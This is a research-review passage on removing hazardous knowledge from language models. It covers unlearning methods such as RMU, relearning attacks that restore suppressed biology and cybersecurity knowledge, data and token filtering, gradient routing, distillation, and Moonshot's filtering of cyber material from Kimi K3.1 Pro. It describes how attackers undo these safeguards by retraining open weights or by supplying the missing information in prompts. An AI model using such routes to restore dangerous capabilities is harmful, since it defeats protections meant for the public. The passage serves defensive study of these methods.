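The test also cannot measure whether unlearning removed a skill. Practice on some programming problems helps with others, so a model that improves after retraining may have recovered the skill or learned it again. Deeb and Roger had to remove the skill-based questions from WMDP for this reason. Their 88 percent figure therefore applies to facts and provides little evidence about whether unlearning removes skills.

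Other researchers have recovered supposedly removed knowledge in several other ways. Shankar and colleagues reviewed unlearning methods up to mid-2026 and found that none of the kinds they reviewed achieved true forgetting.

Suppression can still be useful when a company keeps the weights private. Outsiders can then retrain the model only as far as the company allows, and the company can apply unlearning again before offering the model to users. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this situation and suggest that approved researchers could have access to the original model. Deeb and Roger also accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. Once the weights are public, though, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model.

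### Unlearning that resists retraining

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why retraining works so well. On the forget set, a model's internal states vary a great deal along a few directions that many texts share, and only slightly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the states along the shared directions. Retraining on similar text acts on the same directions, so it quickly reverses the change. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that $T$ steps of retraining reverse is about

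$$1-e^{-b\sigma^2T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the states along the direction and $b$ is a constant. If $b\sigma^2T$ is 3 for a shared direction, retraining reverses 95 percent of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 percent.

Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the shared directions from the states before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the other directions. They got their best results by adding this to two existing techniques. One makes the outputs of MLP layers on hazardous text as different as possible from the original outputs, and the other removes shared directions from each training step. The table compares this combination with RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, using Deeb and Roger's test. Before unlearning, the model scored 65.1 percent on MMLU.

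| Facts to remove | Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| WMDP biology | combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| Historical dates | RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
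| Historical dates | combination | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

This is a large improvement, although much of it came from the existing techniques. With the first technique alone, accuracy on biology after retraining was 58.8 percent. Adding the second cut it to 29.7 percent, and adding the new step cut it to 26.4 percent. RMU also lowered MMLU scores far more here than in the original experiments, which used other models and settings, so the comparison may overstate the combination's advantage.

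A score of 26.4 percent after retraining is about what a model without the knowledge would get. But the method is designed to avoid the directions that different facts share, so it may be hiding each fact separately. Retraining on some facts would then fail to bring back the rest, even though they were still in the model. In the mathematical model, recovery is also slow rather than impossible. I think the result shows that unlearning can survive a demanding test, but leaves open whether the information is gone.

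In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) take a more drastic approach and set selected weights to zero. They choose weights whose inputs are strong on the forget set and weak on the retain set. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input, so retraining on harmless text barely changes a weight whose input is close to zero on that text. Their method lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity from 58.3 to 42.9 percent, and accuracy was 41.7 percent after retraining. With RMU, retraining raised accuracy from 47.9 to 55.2 percent.

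Unlearning lowered MMLU accuracy sharply, from 78.8 to 66.8 percent. Accuracy on the dangerous questions stayed well above guessing. The retraining used only harmless text, which makes this an easier test than Deeb and Roger's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens when an attacker also has some of the forget set, because that text activates the inputs again.

A model can also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, argue that some defences encourage this. These defences simulate retraining, penalize the return of removed facts, and keep the model's answers to harmless questions close to what they were before retraining. The last requirement also penalizes useful changes that any model would make as it learns.

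The remedy is to apply the same simulated retraining to an undefended copy and use that copy as the standard, so that training doesn't penalize changes both models share. Compared with ordinary unlearning, this reduced relearning by an average of 30.4 percentage points when the later training used some of the removed facts, and by 9.9 points when it used harmless data. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. When the copy didn't get the simulated retraining, relearning was similarly low, but the model learned new tasks less well than after ordinary unlearning. One of the two main test sets consists of facts about invented authors that the models learned in fine-tuning, so the gains may not carry over to hazardous knowledge from the original training.

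### The cost to harmless knowledge nearby

Unlearning can damage a model's answers even to questions it normally answers well. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model treated with RMU correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a harmless introduction that mentioned biosecurity. RMU had trained the model to scramble its internal states on text that resembles the forget set, and the introduction apparently triggered this.

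To measure the effect, Ling and colleagues put a WMDP question in front of each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. After RMU, accuracy fell from 56.4 percent on the plain questions to 29.4 percent with the added question, barely better than guessing. Their own method moves the states on hazardous text towards nearby states that ordinary text produces, instead of towards a random point, so the later layers can still process them. Accuracy with this method fell from 56.6 to 43.0 percent, a loss of 13.6 points compared with 27 for RMU.

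Unlearning is difficult partly because harmful and legitimate work in a field use the same terms. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models therefore represent the two similarly in their early and middle layers and separate them mostly in deeper ones. RMU acts in fairly early layers, where the two would be hardest to tell apart. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes methods like RMU for disturbing overlapping representations without selecting which features to change.

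Where the representations of dangerous and general knowledge overlap, a wider cut removes more of both. Chen and colleagues compared their method with an older one that removes whole neurons. On the same Qwen model, the older method lowered the cybersecurity score by 6.8 points and MMLU by 2.4, while theirs lowered them by 15.4 and 12.0. The extra 8.6 points of forgetting came with a further 9.6-point loss of general knowledge. The combination Xiao and colleagues tested lowered MMLU by at most 1.3 points, so the tradeoff needn't be that bad. But Zephyr-7B also lost only one point on MMLU while losing much of its virology knowledge, so a good average doesn't rule out serious damage to closely related subjects.

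Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the role of overlap directly by training six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles and varying how strongly training separated biology from everything else. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology articles. With RMU and one other method, the damage in the models with the most separation was about a quarter of that in the model with the least. With the third method, it was lower by a factor of about 1.3, a difference within the margin of error.

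Unlearning reduced the model's performance more in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in subjects further from biology. The retain set contained no text from these three fields, so nothing directly protected the model's knowledge of them. A developer could add such text, but Li, Pan and colleagues found that closely related material can reteach the model what unlearning is meant to remove.

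The experiment is limited because the training procedure may have changed other things besides the overlap, and the models had only 254 million parameters. RMU also did little damage to the retain set in any of these models, so a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms. Still, the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the differences must come from how the models were trained. A developer who starts with a finished model has to accept whatever overlap that training produced.

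## Can dangerous knowledge be kept apart from general skill during training?

A developer has more options before training a model than after. They can leave the dangerous material out of the training data, or keep it in but confine what the model learns from it to a few weights and then delete those weights. Unlearning also lasts much longer if the developer then trains a new model to copy the unlearned one.

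### Leaving documents out

*Data filtering* removes chosen material before training starts. A perfect filter would produce a model that never learned the subject, which is the standard researchers use for unlearning. The main difficulty is finding the material among hundreds of millions of documents.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data in two steps. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the biology behind the WMDP test. Training documents with at least two of these terms then went to a small classifier, which separated hazardous texts from ordinary biology. Fewer than 10 percent of documents reached the classifier, so running it took less than 1 percent of the training compute. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with at least two listed terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the main training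 data.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so one of their tests had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

The filtered models also withstood retraining far better than models that had only been through unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found that they resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times what earlier defences could withstand. The team also compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's internal states when it processes hazardous text. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but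 taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject, as we would expect if the knowledge is absent rather than just blocked.

An attacker who can run 100 steps of retraining can probably run 10,000, so compute is a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues think good text to retrain on is scarcer. Making the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material should be harder to collect.

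Filtering gives no protection if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Reading a text and answering questions about it is a general skill, which filtering did not remove. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied abstracts.

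The researchers also tried training on false versions of the hazardous papers. This often raised the filtered models' scores. Perhaps the false papers still taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

### Leaving out single words

Removing whole documents from the training data discards useful text. A news report about the war in Syria may contain two sentences on a parasitic disease, and a document-level filter must either remove the report or keep those sentences. Influence scores had already suggested that much of the relevant evidence in a document lies in a few tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026) applied this idea in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to produce models with little medical knowledge that still retained their knowledge of biology.

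The classifier judges each token by the text on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. *Loss masking*, the gentler of the two methods, leaves medical tokens in the text but never trains the model to predict them. *Removal*, the stricter method, also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't use them as context.

A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, the matching unfiltered model used about one 30th of the compute. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this kind of training, so one 7,000th corresponds to a model of about 20 million parameters. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure probably involves some extrapolation.

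The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities were unaffected. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. It also made retraining slower. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, a model treated with RMU needed a thirteenth as many tokens as one trained with token removal, and two thirds as many as one trained with document filtering.

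These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped even a small share of the labels at random, filtering became much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. A large enough model will still learn most of its general abilities from the remaining text, though every ability will be somewhat weaker.

Rathi and Radford point out that the classifier identifies tokens about medicine, while the developer wants to remove tokens that make a model better at medicine. A chapter on statistics might help a model interpret a drug trial without mentioning any drugs, and the filter would not remove it.

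### Confining what the model learns

Gradient descent normally lets every document change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced *gradient routing* in *Gradient Routing* (2024) to control which documents can change which weights. The method multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the data. The mask usually consists of ones and zeros, and a zero blocks the update.

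*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. Suppose that subject is biology, and the model has one general weight and one reserved weight. A batch contains three articles, and the table gives illustrative slopes of the loss for each weight.

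| Article | Label | Slopes before masking (general, reserved) | Slopes used for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | biology | 0.3, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| Napoleon | not biology | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 |
| A spa town and its bacteria | none | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 |

The article on enzymes changes only the reserved weight, because the mask deletes its slope for the general one. The method sets the reserved weight to zero while the model processes the article on Napoleon, so that article changes only the general weight and trains it to work without the reserved one. The unlabelled article changes both weights. The slopes used for the whole batch add up to 0.6 for each weight. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weight to zero.

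This method can beat a filter on the unlabelled articles. Once the reserved weights hold most of the model's knowledge of biology, they respond more strongly to biological text than the other weights do, so gradient descent changes them more even when the text is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients.

They then measured how much knowledge of the unwanted subject still leaks into the general weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. If they had used a filter that missed the same text, the model would have trained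 on all 144 million tokens as usual. Leakage was lower in larger models, though they tested only models with 8 to 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's topic labels are imperfect, and articles on other topics contain some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At the same level of general ability, selective gradient masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. They then retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered one.

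| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking needs 5 to 6 percent more compute to reach the same general ability. This inefficiency may also explain part of the masked model's resistance to relearning biology, because a slightly worse model learns more slowly. The masked model and a weakly filtered model of equal general ability ended up relearning biology at about the same rate. The models were too small for a test like WMDP, so all of these results are based on how well a model predicts text.

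One practical advantage is that a single training run produces two models. A developer could give approved researchers the version with the reserved weights and release the version without them.

*Mixture of experts* models already have parts suited to keeping dangerous knowledge separate. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts. Hazardous tokens update only the removable experts, and general tokens update only the original ones. The hazardous knowledge already in the original experts should decay as they keep training on general text without the removable ones. However, the method freezes the attention layers, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would presumably survive.

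### Giving repeated text its own neurons

Ghosal and colleagues use confinement against verbatim memorization in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), without having to label text by subject. Each sequence has an identifier that determines a small subset of reserved neurons, which are active whenever that sequence appears. Other sequences mostly use other subsets, so they do little to overwrite what these neurons store. The general neurons train on every sequence, and training on other text keeps partly erasing a repeated passage from them, as Eichin and colleagues observed in the Pythia models. The passage is therefore stored increasingly in its reserved neurons, which the developer can switch off after training.

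In small models trained on children's stories, switching off the neurons reserved for memorization left a high loss on the repeated sequences, whereas a normally trained model had almost no loss on them. This worked at every model size tested. But the method requires a passage to have the same identifier each time it recurs, and it isolated memorization less well when the identifiers were 50 percent noise. Copies on the web often differ by a few words, so a developer would have to recognise near-duplicates first. The method would probably do little to isolate facts, because a fact that many documents state in different words has no single identifier.

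Earlier attempts to find where a model stores its memorized text failed. Ordinary training mixes recitation with general language ability, but these results indicate that a training procedure designed to separate the two can largely do so.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

*Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to show that a model's behaviour reveals little about its weights.

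In one experiment, researchers trained one model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. The first model now appeared to have forgotten Korean completely, but when retrained on Korean, it learned much faster than the oracle did. A third model, trained to imitate the oracle from random weights, behaved like the first but had never learned Korean, and it learned the language about as slowly as the oracle.

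This suggests a way to fix unlearning that only hides knowledge. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to a teacher model, then trains a fresh student model on the teacher's outputs. The student learns only from those outputs, so if the teacher's knowledge of Korean no longer affects them, the student has no way to acquire it.

Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods. The students always relearned more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data. How well a student resists relearning depends on its teacher. In an arithmetic version of the experiment, meant to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU produced a teacher that still got 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems right and only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems. Its student resisted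 relearning less well than the student of a better teacher, whose scores were 1.3 and 80 percent.

Training a fresh student takes a great deal of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.21. More damage destroys more of the hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as hard to retrain as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It took 60 to 80 percent of the compute and required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

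### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Most of these experiments used small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reported a comparison on a model close to the frontier. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

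Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the 57 points the unfiltered version had gained over K3. Either exploiting software relies largely on general programming ability, or the filter missed much of the material that teaches it.

There is good reason to suspect the filter. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so whatever K3 had learned about security from its original data was still in the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages, namely additional training on selected text and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of training.

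Leftover knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because K3 had the same knowledge and solved only a third of the tasks. The later training must have added something or taught the model to use the knowledge it already had. That training still included general coding tasks, so programming ability is the obvious candidate.

General coding scores seem to point the other way. On Moonshot's own test of long programming projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent and K3 scored 55.95 percent, a much smaller improvement than the jump from 33 to 81. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reports that K3 did well on general benchmarks but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. So a model can be good at programming and still be fairly poor at exploits.

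But a small gain in reliability can produce a large jump on a task with many steps. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and all of them must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes 35 percent of the exploits. At 98 percent per step it completes 82 percent, and at 99 percent, 90 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a general improvement in careful, persistent work could account for most of the rise since K3, with the security data only raising reliability from 98 to 99 percent per step.

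General skill therefore explains more of the score, but we can't rule out from Moonshot's numbers that the filter missed some exploit material. Training models with progressively stricter filters would test this. If exploit scores kept falling while general coding scores stayed level, the first filter was incomplete, but if both fell together, the skills are hard to separate.

### Does removal work for facts and fail for procedures?

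O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. They say it has been less reliable at suppressing tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge. If so, filtering should also fail for general procedures. Biology and hacking appear to fit this pattern, since filtering lowered biology scores to chance on one test but lowered the exploit score by only 9.5 points.

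The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because one team filtered a small model from the start and the other filtered a very large one late. The tests also differed. The biology models had to answer from memory, whereas Moonshot's test, as Maier describes it, gives the model the program's source code, a hint and up to three attempts. That is closer to an open-book exam, and the filtered biology models also did well on open-book tests. The subject itself doesn't seem to decide the outcome either, since RMU sharply lowered WMDP scores in both subjects.

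There are also clear counterexamples. Multiplication and division are procedures, and producing grammatical Spanish or Korean is mostly procedural too. Researchers removed all of these abilities from small models, and the resulting models resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data. Facts can also be hard to remove, as Sindlinger and colleagues found when they deleted the Wikipedia sentences that stated them.

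A better predictor is whether the remaining data still teach what was removed. English stories teach almost no Spanish, so removing the Spanish text removes the model's ability in Spanish. But a text that mentions Paris and French politics in the same paragraph helps a model place Paris in France, even without stating that fact. Feldman's argument for memorizing rare examples also depends on how little the other examples reveal. Moonshot's comparison is in effect a memorization score for a whole group of documents, equal to 0.905 − 0.81, or about 0.1. This kind of score tends to be high for rare facts and low for widely useful procedures, which is why the original hypothesis is often right.

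How much a model can learn from the remaining data also depends on how capable it is. Multiplication is repeated addition, so a strong enough model that knew only addition might work it out, although the small models in the experiment did not. A capable model could recover some removed facts in the same way, but it could not deduce an arbitrary fact, such as the year a paper came out. Whether an input crashes a program follows from the program's code, and a model that can run the program can test it. Whether a mutation makes a virus spread more easily also follows from general principles, but the reasoning is much less certain, and checking it takes a laboratory. Removing facts from the training data should therefore stay effective for longer in biology than in cybersecurity, even when the facts are equally rare.

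None of the filtering experiments on biology or medicine used a model strong enough to test this. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered version only until it got half the WMDP biology questions right. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through the filter, or from a handful of pages it finds with a search tool.
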